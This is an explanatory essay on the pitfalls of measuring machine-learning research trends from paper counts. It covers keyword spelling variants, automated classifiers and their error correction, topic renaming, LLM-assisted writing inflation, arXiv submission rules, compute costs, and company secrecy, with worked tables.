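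Reinforcement learning has the same problem. The count of 1,202 papers covers a family of methods that includes deep, offline and multi-agent reinforcement learning, while the label "reinforcement learning" alone covers only about 595. The website AI World merged reinforcement learning with robotics, and the combined category was the dominant field at NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025. Under Khanbayov and Kurban's labels, large language models had overtaken reinforcement learning at NeurIPS by 2025.

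Splitting a topic into narrow terms tends to exaggerate its growth, because a few extra papers can multiply a small count. In Khanbayov and Kurban's data, "agent" grew 4.3-fold between 2024 and 2025, "agents" 8.3-fold and "llm agents" 11-fold. These overlapping names for programs that carry out tasks over many steps, together with "multi-agent system", account for just over 150 papers. An analyst who used only the fastest-growing of the four terms would report a far steeper rise than one who merged them.

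### Sorting the papers

Author keywords draw on the knowledge of the people who wrote the paper and are free to collect, but authors can word them however they like. Paper Copilot's *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* lists five versions of one keyword: "Large Language Models" on 201 papers, "LLM" on 137, "Large Language Model" on 93, "large language models" on 88 and "LLMs" on 65. It also lists "Reinforcement Learning" on 174 papers and "reinforcement learning" on 103. Comparing only the most common version of each keyword gives 201 papers against 174. Merging the versions gives up to 584 against 277. The first total is an upper limit because a few papers may list two of the language-model versions.

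González-Márquez and Kobak merged such variants by hand. They took the 200 most frequent ICLR keywords, combined those that meant the same thing, dropped very broad ones such as "deep learning", and kept the classes that had at least 50 papers. Each paper could belong to only one class, and they assigned the rarer keywords first. This avoids double counting but shrinks the broad topics. For example, 411 papers list "robustness" but only 175 are in the robustness class, and 1,608 papers list "reinforcement learning" but its class has 1,266. The classes cover only about half of the papers, so dividing by the number of labelled papers would almost double every share. It would also bias the trend if authors in some years used more unusual keywords.

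Some conferences also assign each paper a category from an apparently fixed list. A dataset of ICML 2026 papers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, lists a "primary area" for each paper. One paper on training language-model agents is under reinforcement learning, in a subdivision called "everything else". Fixed categories avoid the spelling problem, but an analyst has to check that the list stayed the same from year to year.

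Software can extract keywords from a paper's text. Khanbayov and Kurban used KeyBERT, which is built on the language model BERT. KeyBERT turns the text and each candidate phrase into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and ranks the phrases by how close they are to the text. A further step favours phrases that differ from one another, so that one paper does not receive several near-identical labels. Khanbayov and Kurban applied this process to titles and, where available, author keywords, then matched the results to a list of standard terms for each conference.

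A program that labels papers applies the same procedure to all of them, including those without author-supplied keywords. But if it works mostly from titles, it will miss methods that the title does not mention. Khanbayov and Kurban note that ACL authors tend to name the task, such as recognising names in text, while ICML authors tend to name the method. The program could therefore undercount reinforcement learning at ACL.

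The standard terms did not fully solve the spelling problem either. Khanbayov and Kurban write that they treated "LLM", "large language model" and "large language models" as one family when adding up conferences. But their ranking of topics over the whole period still lists the singular and plural separately, in first and second place, and also separates "diffusion model" from "diffusion models". On average papers per year, reinforcement learning scores 1.00, "large language model" 0.69 and "large language models" 0.50. If few papers carry both language-model labels, which is likely given the step favouring different phrases, the merged entry would score at least 1.19 and move reinforcement learning from first place to second on volume.

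That ranking also includes a growth score, which is the ratio of later to earlier papers, scaled to the fastest-growing method. Large language models have a ratio of about 300 because there were almost no early papers on them. Reinforcement learning, which already had a literature in 2017, scores 0.00 for growth despite an 8.7-fold rise. An analyst checking whether a method is gaining attention should use the yearly shares, because a combined score hides how much each component contributes.

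Topic models group papers with similar text, without a preset list of topics. Xue and colleagues converted each title and abstract into an embedding, compressed the embeddings and ran a clustering program that looks for dense groups. OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 then named each of the more than 300 clusters. Topic models can reveal a topic before its researchers have agreed on a name. But the software sets the boundaries, so a cluster may mix a method with an application that often appears beside it. Adding another year of papers can also change the clusters, which makes a long time series hard to maintain.

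González-Márquez and Kobak tested how well text similarity predicts a paper's topic. For each labelled ICLR abstract, they found the ten most similar abstracts and predicted its class by majority vote. An old method based on word counts was right 59.2% of the time, and the best commercial embedding model reached only 62.3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. Three models trained specifically on scientific text did worse than the word counts. Some predictions counted as wrong may be reasonable, because a paper on robustness in reinforcement learning, for example, could fairly be labelled with either topic. Newer embedding models may do better, but an analyst should still read some of the papers in a cluster before assuming that it matches a method.

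Finally, an analyst can give a language model the written definition and ask it to classify each paper. In 2026, a team did this for AI safety, meaning work on preventing advanced AI systems from acting in harmful or unintended ways. The team used DeepSeek V4 Flash to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 through ICML 2026 and place each paper in one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to it on a seven-point scale.

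| Year | Safety's share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (no NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers rose 111-fold and their share 25-fold. The missing NeurIPS papers make the 2026 count too low, but they probably have little effect on the share, since the three conferences had similar shares in the team's data.

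Unlike keyword matching, a language model can apply a definition to papers that never use the topic's name. The team published its instructions and the reasoning the model produced for each paper. It acknowledged that the boundary between safety and related subjects such as fairness is unclear, that the model saw only titles and abstracts, and that counting accepted papers misses much of the safety work in preprints, workshops, reports and blog posts.

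Xue and colleagues avoided this approach because language models were slow and assigned topics inconsistently across large collections. A short fixed list of classes, like the safety team's, should reduce the inconsistency because the model cannot invent new topics. An analyst can measure the remaining inconsistency by running the model twice on the same thousand papers and checking how often its answers differ.

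The count also depends on the definition here. González-Márquez and Kobak put 870 ICLR submissions in their class for adversarial research, which covers inputs designed to fool a network and defences against them. At ICLR's average acceptance rate of 31%, that would be about 270 accepted papers from one conference up to 2024. The safety team found only 298 papers on adversarial robustness at three conferences up to 2026. Its model must have put much of this research in other classes, perhaps because it concerned ordinary image classifiers. If the definition included that research, the count would start from far more than nine papers in 2019 and rise much less than 25-fold.

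### Checking by hand and correcting the share

Methods for sorting papers by topic make mistakes, and an analyst can estimate how many only by reading papers. Usually, two people label a random sample without seeing the program's answers and settle their disagreements, and the analyst then compares their labels with the program's. The true positive rate, or recall, is the proportion of papers on the topic that the program flagged. The false positive rate is the proportion of papers on other topics that it flagged.

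Khanbayov and Kurban do not report checking their labels against human readers, and the summary of the safety count gives no error rates. Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 summarise every paper, then checked the summaries with software that compared their wording and embeddings with the original papers. However, a summary can closely resemble a paper and still lead to the wrong topic. Liu and colleagues use these summaries to describe a shift at NeurIPS from reinforcement learning towards graph networks and self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled data. Khanbayov and Kurban found that reinforcement learning grew every year across their five conferences and reached 505 papers at NeurIPS in 2025. Both descriptions could be right if one concerns the share of papers and the other the number, but without a hand check it is hard to tell a real difference from a sorting error.

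With both error rates, an analyst can correct the observed share. If the true share is p, the program flags p × (true positive rate) correctly and (1 − p) × (false positive rate) wrongly, and the observed share is their sum. Solving for p gives

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

Suppose a program flags 90% of the papers on a rare topic and 1% of all others. These invented rates would look excellent in most reports. A conference publishes 10,000 papers a year, of which 50 are on the topic in year 1 and 200 in year 2.

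| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers truly on the topic | 50 | 200 |
| Flagged correctly | 45 | 180 |
| Flagged by mistake | about 100 | 98 |
| Observed share | 1.45% | 2.78% |
| Corrected share | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The program makes the topic look almost three times as large as it is in year 1, because it wrongly counts about 1% of the 9,950 other papers. It also hides most of the growth, since the topic quadrupled but its observed share less than doubled. For year 1, the formula gives (1.445% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.5%, the true share.

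The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false positive rate. If the analyst read 500 papers on other subjects and found that the program had wrongly flagged five, the estimated rate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%. At the lower end, the corrected share for year 1 is about 1.3%. At the upper end it is negative, which is impossible. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would require reading about 38,000 papers.

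For a rare topic, it takes less work to read the papers the program flagged. In year 1 there are 145, of which 45 would be on the topic. The analyst then reads a sample of the unflagged papers to look for any the program missed. If a sample of 1,000 contains none, it is likely that no more than about 0.3% of the unflagged papers, or some 30, are on the topic. The true number is then probably between 45 and 75, and the analyst has read fewer than 1,200 papers. An analyst who wants a trend should repeat the check in an early and a late year, because a program can recognise today's vocabulary better than that of 2019.

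Such errors are unlikely to explain the growth in the safety count. The model flagged only 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019, so its false positive rate that year can hardly have been far above 0.3%. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it flagged in 2026 would be mistakes. The rate may have risen as more papers on language models came close to the boundary, but it would have to be many times higher to account for the 8.3% of papers flagged in 2026.

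The 25-fold growth is much less certain. If the model had a false positive rate of 0.2% and missed a fifth of the true safety papers (both figures are invented), the corrected shares would be about 0.17% in 2019 and 10.2% in 2026, a 61-fold rise. If chance could have made the count of nine papers slightly higher or lower, the rise could have been anywhere from 13-fold to 55-fold even before any correction. An analyst can report with some confidence that safety papers, as the team defines them, grew to roughly a twelfth of the papers at these conferences, but should not rely on the growth factor.

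### Reporting the uncertainty

A statistical margin of error covers chance but leaves out the choices that the analyst made. For reinforcement learning, those choices matter more.

| Collection | What counts as reinforcement learning | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five conferences, 2025 | The single label | 595 of 19,800 | 3.0% |
| Five conferences, 2025 | The label and its sub-topics | 1,202 of 19,800 | 6.1% |
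| NeurIPS 2025 | The label and its sub-topics | 505 of 5,286 | 9.6% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The author keyword in two spellings | 277 of 5,526 | 5.0% |
| ICLR submissions, 2017–2024 | One class, with sub-topics counted elsewhere | 1,266 of 24,445 | 5.2% |
| ICLR submissions, 2017–2024 | The same class plus the offline, multi-agent and model-based classes | 1,706 of 24,445 | 7.0% |

The top four rows describe the same year, yet their largest share is more than three times their smallest. At NeurIPS alone, counting by the label and its sub-topics finds nearly twice as many papers as counting by author keyword. An analyst should therefore publish the counting rule, the collection of papers, the denominator and at least one alternative count beside the main one. Khanbayov and Kurban do part of this by explaining in a caption why two of their charts have different totals for reinforcement learning.

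Changes over time are often more reliable than figures for a single year, provided that the analyst keeps the counting rule fixed, because some errors affect every year alike. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had the phrase "language model" in their keywords, which was under 4% of the 8,733 papers in 2022. In 2025 the phrase appeared in 3,720 of 19,800 papers, or almost 19%. That rise is too large to be explained by spelling, missing papers or a shift between conferences, but any of these could explain reinforcement learning's rise from 5.6% to 6.1%.

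## Correcting for changes in paper counts that have nothing to do with capability

A topic's share of papers can change when capability does not, because it also depends on how authors name their work, how long a paper takes to write, what an archive accepts and how much an experiment costs. Dividing by all papers corrects for the growth of the whole field but not for these other factors, so an analyst can measure the share accurately and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

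### Standard methods drop out of the keywords

Authors choose keywords that set their paper apart, so they stop listing a method once nearly every paper uses it. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) ranks the author keywords of ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2025. Kim, Lee and Lee merged abbreviations with full terms by hand and left out papers that the chairs had rejected without review. The table lists the changes to the twenty most common keywords.

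| Year | Entered the top 20 | Left the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | meta-learning, stochastic gradient descent, variational autoencoder | computer vision, domain adaptation, LSTM |
| 2020 | graph neural network, interpretability, robustness, transformer | machine learning, recurrent neural network, stochastic gradient descent, variational autoencoder |
| 2021 | adversarial robustness, contrastive learning, self-supervised learning | adversarial examples, convolutional neural network, variational inference |
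| 2022 | computer vision, continual learning, federated learning | adversarial robustness, deep reinforcement learning, unsupervised learning |
| 2023 | diffusion model, language model, large language model, offline reinforcement learning | computer vision, generative adversarial network, interpretability, meta-learning |
| 2024 | computer vision, interpretability | offline reinforcement learning, transfer learning |
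| 2025 | alignment, benchmark, evaluation, foundation model, in-context learning | computer vision, contrastive learning, generalization, natural language processing, neural network |

About 17% of the list changed each year. Only five of the twenty keywords from 2018 stayed on it throughout: deep learning, reinforcement learning, generative model, optimization and representation learning. "Deep learning" may have stayed because authors add it to say which field they work in, even though almost everyone at ICLR uses deep learning. "Neural network" dropped off the list in 2025, although the language models that dominate the field are neural networks.

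Two terms left the keyword list in 2020 for different reasons, which the list alone cannot distinguish. Recurrent neural networks, the family that includes the LSTM, lost their place in language modelling to the Transformer, which entered the list that year. Researchers had not abandoned the other term, stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network using a small random sample of the data at each step. AdamW and its rivals are all versions of it.

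Dropping off a top-20 list is also weak evidence that a topic shrank, because faster-growing topics can displace it. ICLR submissions rose by 59.8% in 2025, so any of the five keywords that dropped off that year could have gained papers. "Computer vision" dropped off three times and returned twice, probably because it ranks close to twentieth. A keyword's share of papers is a better measure than its rank.

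Searching full texts can show whether researchers still use a method that they no longer name in their abstracts. Xue and colleagues had a language model read each paper and record its methods, network designs, datasets and hardware. They compared this system's topic summaries with those of a version that searched only abstracts. Five doctoral students rated the accuracy of the summaries at 4.50 out of 5 for the full system and 3.70 for the abstract-only version. Xue and colleagues explain that abstracts often omit details such as the datasets, which is also a problem when counting papers.

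The analyst has to separate papers that use a method from those that only mention it, because a paper may name the LSTM only as history or as a weaker baseline. The analyst can read a hundred hits to see how many use the method in their own system, then calculate the share of relevant papers that do. Suppose two methods both fall from 6% of keywords to 2%. If the share of relevant papers using the first rises from 20% to 70% while the share using the second falls from 20% to 4%, the first has become standard and researchers have abandoned the second. For a standard method, the share of use is the better measure of adoption, while the keyword share still measures how many people are studying the method itself.

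Khanbayov and Kurban found only modest and uneven growth in papers labelled "transformer". Yet the Transformer is one of the few innovations that Barnett found in both Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

### Names change while the work continues

A topic's paper count can also change because authors rename the topic or group it under a broader label. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 64 ACL papers on neural machine translation in 2019, its peak year, and found that the count was flat from 2022. In their collection, ACL grew from 1,651 papers in 2022 to 4,547 in 2025, so a flat count means the topic's share of papers fell by nearly two-thirds.

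Part of that fall may come from the name. "Neural" once separated translation by neural network from older statistical methods, and authors had little need for the word once neural networks became the standard method. Many translation researchers now work with large language models, and software may label their papers as language model research. But some of the decline is probably real, because Xue and colleagues grouped papers by the similarity of their text and also found translation flat or declining.

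The label "pre-trained language models" declined through the same process. It peaked at ACL in 2021, before "large language models" replaced it. The newer label rose from 5 ACL papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025, an 89-fold increase. Across all five conferences, papers with the phrase "language model", which covers both names, rose about 11-fold over the same years. The two figures cover different collections, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the 89-fold rise came from a change of name. The 11-fold rise is still far larger than the growth of the conferences.

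Renaming also appears in the ICLR keywords. "Adversarial examples" left the list in 2021, the year "adversarial robustness" entered. "Adversarial robustness" left a year later, while "robustness" stayed. "Deep reinforcement learning" left in 2022 while "reinforcement learning" remained, so an analyst who tracked only the longer name would have seen an apparent decline in the method.

A sign of renaming is that one label becomes less common as another becomes more common, and many papers from the changeover years use both. Papers under the two names should also cite much of the same earlier work. The correction is to count every paper that uses either name.

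| Year | All papers | Old name | New name | Either name | Share with either name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1,250 | 35 | 30 | 50 | 4.0% |
| 3 | 1,600 | 14 | 60 | 64 | 4.0% |

The topic has held a constant 4% of papers, even though the old name seems to be falling out of use and the new one quickly becoming more common. Adding the two counts for year 2 would give 65 papers instead of 50, because the 15 papers that use both names would be counted twice.

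Merging names works when they mean nearly the same thing, but not when a broad label has absorbed a narrower task. Adding all language-model papers to the translation count, for example, would make translation research appear to grow rapidly. In such cases the analyst needs a written definition of the task, such as "the main experiment is translation", and has to apply it to every paper regardless of its label.

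### Writing a paper has become cheaper

Language models can now draft text, write code and run analyses. If this reduces the work needed to produce a paper, researchers may write more papers without learning more. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this effect using 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, drawn from arXiv, the biology archive bioRxiv and the social science archive SSRN.

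One study had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choice with that of the originals. It dated each author's adoption of language models to their first abstract that looked machine-assisted, then compared adopters' output with that of similar authors who had not adopted. Adopters' output rose by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The estimates ranged from 23.7% on arXiv, for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, to 89.3% on bioRxiv, for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

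Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their design does not identify a cause. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a more specific objection from the economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet. An author who posts many papers in a month is more likely to be flagged that month. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of human-written abstracts, an author with one paper has a 5% chance of at least one false flag, and an author with three has about a 14% chance. The method therefore tends to date adoption to a time when output was already rising. In simulations, Renault and colleagues found similar increases even when language models had no effect. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) defends the link against this objection, so the dispute remains open.

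Contaldi (2026) fitted a growth trend with a seasonal pattern to arXiv's monthly paper counts from January 2022 to November 2025, then measured how far the next ten months departed from it. This method doesn't require detecting machine-written text. In late 2025, several developers had released models that could work unsupervised for long periods. Paper counts were 17% above the trend outside computer science and 27% above it in mathematics.

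The excess in computer science was only 5.5%, and arXiv's categories for artificial intelligence and language processing were 5% and 21% below their trends. The latest surge therefore seems to have distorted paper counts less in machine learning than in mathematics. This evidence is weak, though, because the artificial intelligence category had been growing by 47% a year, and that trend may already include machine-assisted papers. A slowdown in other research could also have hidden an increase in them.

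Contaldi's figures cast some doubt on the 36% estimate. Outside computer science, submissions grew by 8.1% a year from 2022 to 2025, about the archive's historical rate, which would be surprising if many authors had raised their output by a third. An AI agent did Contaldi's analysis and wrote the first draft in under four hours, work that he estimates would have taken him at least a working week by conventional means. No referee has checked the preprint, but the counts are public, so other researchers can easily repeat the analysis.

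When papers become easier to write, a topic's share changes only if its paper count grows proportionally more than the rest of the field's. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimated how much of the text in 1,121,912 papers from 2020 to 2024 had been modified by language models. The estimates rose fastest in computer science, and were higher in crowded research areas, in shorter papers and among authors who often post preprints. A crowded topic may therefore gain share because its papers are easier to produce.

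An analyst can calculate how uneven the inflation would have to be to explain a rise. If a topic's share goes from s₀ to s₁, its papers must have been inflated, relative to all others, by a factor of

[s₁ / (1 − s₁)] ÷ [s₀ / (1 − s₀)].

The share of papers about language models at the five conferences rose from at most 3.9% in 2022 to 18.8% in 2025, so their number relative to other papers grew by a factor of at least 5.7. Easier writing cannot explain that rise, because the largest gain that Kusumegi and colleagues estimate for any group that adopted writing tools is a factor of 1.9. Reinforcement learning rose from 5.6% in 2017 to 6.1% in 2025, a factor of only 1.08. A modest difference in how much authors on different topics use writing tools would be enough to produce that. Analysts should allow for larger effects in 2026, because Contaldi found that mathematics submissions in September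 were more than double those of a year earlier.

A jump in single-author papers can be a sign that a topic is affected. Such papers rose by about 70% in both mathematics and condensed matter physics in the first nine months of 2026, while experimental particle physics, where large collaborations make the measurements, had no comparable shift. An analyst can look for the same jump within a machine learning topic, or compare the topic's share of submissions with its share of acceptances at ICLR, since referees may reject papers with little substance.

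Counting authors instead of papers would have removed only about a third of the growth in mathematics, because most of the increase came from a larger number of authors. Screening for obvious errors would catch even fewer cases. The Next Web describes a study that found a fabricated reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. Even after that tenfold rise, checking for fabricated references would identify fewer than 0.4% of papers.

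### Archives change what they accept

A new rule can suddenly change the number of papers on a topic. Cohen (2026), the director of the social science archive SocArXiv, reports that it paused new submissions about AI in November 2025 and turned away papers on AI models for about three months, with case-by-case exceptions for some empirical research on AI in society. A count of AI papers there would show a sharp drop caused only by the moderators' workload.

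arXiv has tightened its own rules several times. It now asks for proof of peer-reviewed acceptance before it takes review articles or position papers in computer science, as The Decoder reports. Since 21 January 2026, first-time submitters have needed the endorsement of an established author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). arXiv also suspends authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked machine output, such as references to papers that do not exist. CERN Courier (2026) calls this a "one-strike rule".

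The broadest rule took effect on 1 October 2026, when arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a calendar month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls it a stopgap and gives the September submission totals that prompted it: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026. According to The Insider, a Russian news outlet, rejected papers count toward the limit, and a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it. Co-authors can therefore submit more papers by taking turns uploading them.

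The limit had no visible effect on the total in its first weeks. Contaldi counted 31,672 submissions by 23 October, 14% more than in the whole of October 2025. The limit could still change the mix of topics if heavy submitters cluster in a few of them. In September 2026, 23.5% of mathematics papers had at least one author who appeared on three or more papers that month, so the limit could have displaced at most that share of them.

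Even when the rules don't change, a category's measured growth depends on whether one counts submissions or listings. The Insider reports that the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years. In Contaldi's data, which include papers cross-listed from other categories, it about doubled. The two sources probably count different things, so an analyst should not measure growth by taking one year's count from each.

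An analyst can detect the effect of an archive's rule by marking its date on the chart and looking for a step in the archive's paper count that does not appear elsewhere. If the rule affects one type of paper, removing that type from every year makes the years comparable again. For arXiv's computer science section, this means leaving out review and position papers from both before and after the rule. If a rule affects nearly everyone, as the monthly limit does, conference papers are the safer series.

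### Some topics cost more to study

A small group can run many low-compute experiments in the time another group takes for one large training run, so topics that need little compute should produce more papers for the same effort. Xue and colleagues tested part of this idea by converting the hardware that papers report into hours on one type of Nvidia chip and comparing the totals with paper output.

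Research on model compression, efficiency and interpretability (the study of how a network reaches its outputs) produced many papers with relatively little compute, while some work on agents used a great deal of compute for few papers. But generative models and systems that combine images with text used the most compute and also produced the most papers. Low cost is evidently not the only reason researchers choose a topic, and a popular topic can attract enough money to pay for expensive experiments.

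Universities and companies also choose different topics. Tsinghua University's topics include compressing large models into small ones and defending networks against deceptive inputs. Microsoft leads on running large language models efficiently and on mathematical reasoning. Xue and colleagues relate the companies' choices partly to their advantages in data and compute. But Google's characteristic topics include speech recognition and machine translation, which smaller groups can also study. Xue and colleagues do not compare the compute available to each kind of institution, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the difference comes from cost.

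Part of the growth in language-model papers may come from people testing models that others trained, which is often much cheaper than training new ones. Xue and colleagues found that papers on benchmarks, which are fixed tests with a scoring rule, rose from 10.07% of their collection in 2022 to 18.16% in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from incomplete data, but "benchmark" and "evaluation" also both entered ICLR's top twenty keywords that year.

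If research on one topic consistently costs more than research on another, the difference distorts comparisons between them but largely cancels out when an analyst follows one topic over time. Changes in cost, however, distort the trend within a topic. If a developer releases a large model for anyone to download, groups that could never have trained it can study it, and the number of papers can jump before the method has improved. A sign of this is that the typical compute per paper on the topic falls as the number of papers rises.

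No single weighting removes the problem. Suppose 90 papers on topic A each use 100 hours of computing and 10 papers on topic B each use 20,000. Topic A has 90% of the papers but about 4% of the compute. An analyst can report both figures and divide each topic into papers that train a large model, adapt an existing one, or only test one. Comparing topics within one of these groups reduces the effect of differences in compute, though papers that do not report their hardware are still missing from the compute figures.

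### A checklist

For machine learning conference papers, these errors probably rank as follows, from largest to smallest. The order is partly a judgement because only some of them have published estimates.

1. List every name the topic has had and count papers that carry any of them. If a broader label has absorbed the topic, sort papers by a written definition instead.
2. If the share is falling, search full texts for use of the method before concluding that researchers have abandoned it.
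3. When comparing topics, separate papers that train large models from papers that adapt or test existing ones.
4. Mark the dates of rule changes and check any sudden step against a collection with different rules. For preprints, do this first, because a rule can remove a topic from an archive altogether.
5. Calculate the uneven inflation that would explain the rise. If the factor is below about 2, look for signs of cheaper writing before treating the rise as growth in research attention.

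## Allowing for work that is not published

The corrections so far apply only to published papers. Companies train nearly all of the strongest models and choose which results to release. They have the most reason to withhold a method when it works well and rivals could copy it, so a paper count can level off just as a method becomes important.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, reports that companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. But among AI papers from 2024 with known affiliations, universities produced 68.1% and companies 11.5%.

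### Company papers at conferences

Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, tracked company authors at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two general AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, from 2014 to 2024. They used Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify, from the text of 56,800 papers, which ones had a company author. They checked the model against 160 randomly chosen papers that they labelled by hand, and it scored above 90% for affiliation on a measure that combines precision and recall.

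Among papers with experiments, the share with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has fallen since, though it was still higher in 2024 than in 2014. Coakley and colleagues describe this as a fall in the number of company papers, but their chart shows percentages. Since ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted nearly twice as many papers in 2024 as in 2021, the share would have to drop by almost half for companies to be publishing fewer papers there.

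The measure also counts a paper by ten Google employees the same as a paper by nine academics and one Google employee. In *Towards Industrial Convergence*, Houssard (2025) examined about 9,250 papers with public code and found that company authors appear mostly in mixed teams. A company could therefore stop publishing its internal work and still have its name on many papers. Coakley and colleagues suggest that much of what companies still submit may be essentially academic research, or work that no longer gives them a competitive edge.

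A second study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), searched the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten conferences for company names. The share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are lower limits, since authors sometimes forget to name a funder and a paper written entirely by a company's own staff may have no funder to acknowledge. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS because the study's database did not include it.

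The papers that companies fund are unusually influential.

| Funding | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 |
| Public or non-profit only | 25,190 | 44 | 171 |
| None acknowledged | 19,820 | 10 | 49 |

Losing a few company papers could therefore remove more of the influential literature than the change in their share suggests. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers have high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. Those percentages match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. This ratio favours small groups because the h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the medians are a safer comparison.

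Stanford HAI's AI Index has a more recent sign of the same change. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, companies produced 17 in 2021, 19 in 2022 and 6 in 2024. The index puts joint papers by companies and universities in a separate category, so some of this fall may be a move towards joint work. The 2024 list may also change as citations accumulate.

Semafor reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* (February 2024) that leading AI firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. It linked the change to the race that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That race may have deepened the decline in company papers but cannot have started it, because both studies put the turning point earlier. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were already moving to cheaper and faster ways of publishing, and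 that cost-cutting may have played a part.

### Start-ups that publish little or nothing

In July 2026, Loisel, Sandoval-Lentisco and Ioannidis posted a preprint on 317 AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion. They searched for papers and preprints from 1998 to 2025 with a company researcher as first or last author, the positions that usually indicate a leading role. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports that 166 of the companies (52.4%) had none. Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. A company's valuation had almost no correlation with its number of papers (0.017).

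The unicorns led 950 of the 919,486 AI papers that the researchers counted for 2025, or about 0.1%. The share would be nearly 0.4% if measured against the AI Index's narrower count of about 258,000 papers for 2024, which covers English-language work in computer science. Both shares are small, but they don't show that the start-ups are becoming more secretive. Celina Zhao's report in *Science* magazine, reproduced in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*, gives a total of 2,077 publications for the whole period. If both counts follow the same rule, nearly half of those appeared in 2025.

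The sample also differs from the group that matters most for judging methods. It leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which are publicly traded, and it probably includes many firms that build products on other companies' models and have no new training method to publish. OpenAI, the most relevant case, received 39.4% of all the citations, yet only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers.

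Companies have commercial reasons not to publish. Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, told *Science* that drug companies can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Google published the Transformer in 2017 and patented parts of it, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, doubts that anyone pays Google for it. The preprint also didn't count blog posts or technical reports, which many AI companies now use instead of journals, so a company with no qualifying papers may still have described its methods in public.

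### What developers leave out

A company may announce a model without explaining how it made the model. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and they released it as open source for only four. In 2020 the two groups were about equal in size. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the parameter count, amount of training data or training time for several of their largest models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this may only be because the developers of the largest models no longer report them.

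Epoch AI, a research group that keeps the database of models behind these figures, can still estimate training compute from what is known about the hardware, or by counting the calculations that the model's design and data would require. When neither is possible, it may infer compute by comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of models whose compute is known. An analyst testing whether compute explains a rise in scores should leave out the estimates based on scores, because they were made by assuming that compute and scores are related.

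A broader measure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the researchers changed the criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. Some individual changes are easier to interpret. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and it did not publish a technical report for Llama 4, so outsiders cannot catalogue that model's innovations as Barnett did for Llama 3.

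The index also covers risks, uses and effects on society, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a company hides its methods. DeepSeek scored in the bottom half, although it had described DeepSeek-V3 in enough detail for Barnett's catalogue. An analyst studying a training method should use the parts of the index that cover training and ignore the total score.

### Papers and models by country

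If paper counts tracked capability well, the country with the most papers should also produce the most leading models. The AI Index has figures for both.

| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI papers, 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% |
| Share of AI citations, 2024 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Papers among the 100 most cited, 2024 | 41 | 46 |
| Notable models, 2025 (PDF) | 30 | 50 |
| Notable models, 2025 (web page) | 35 | 59 |

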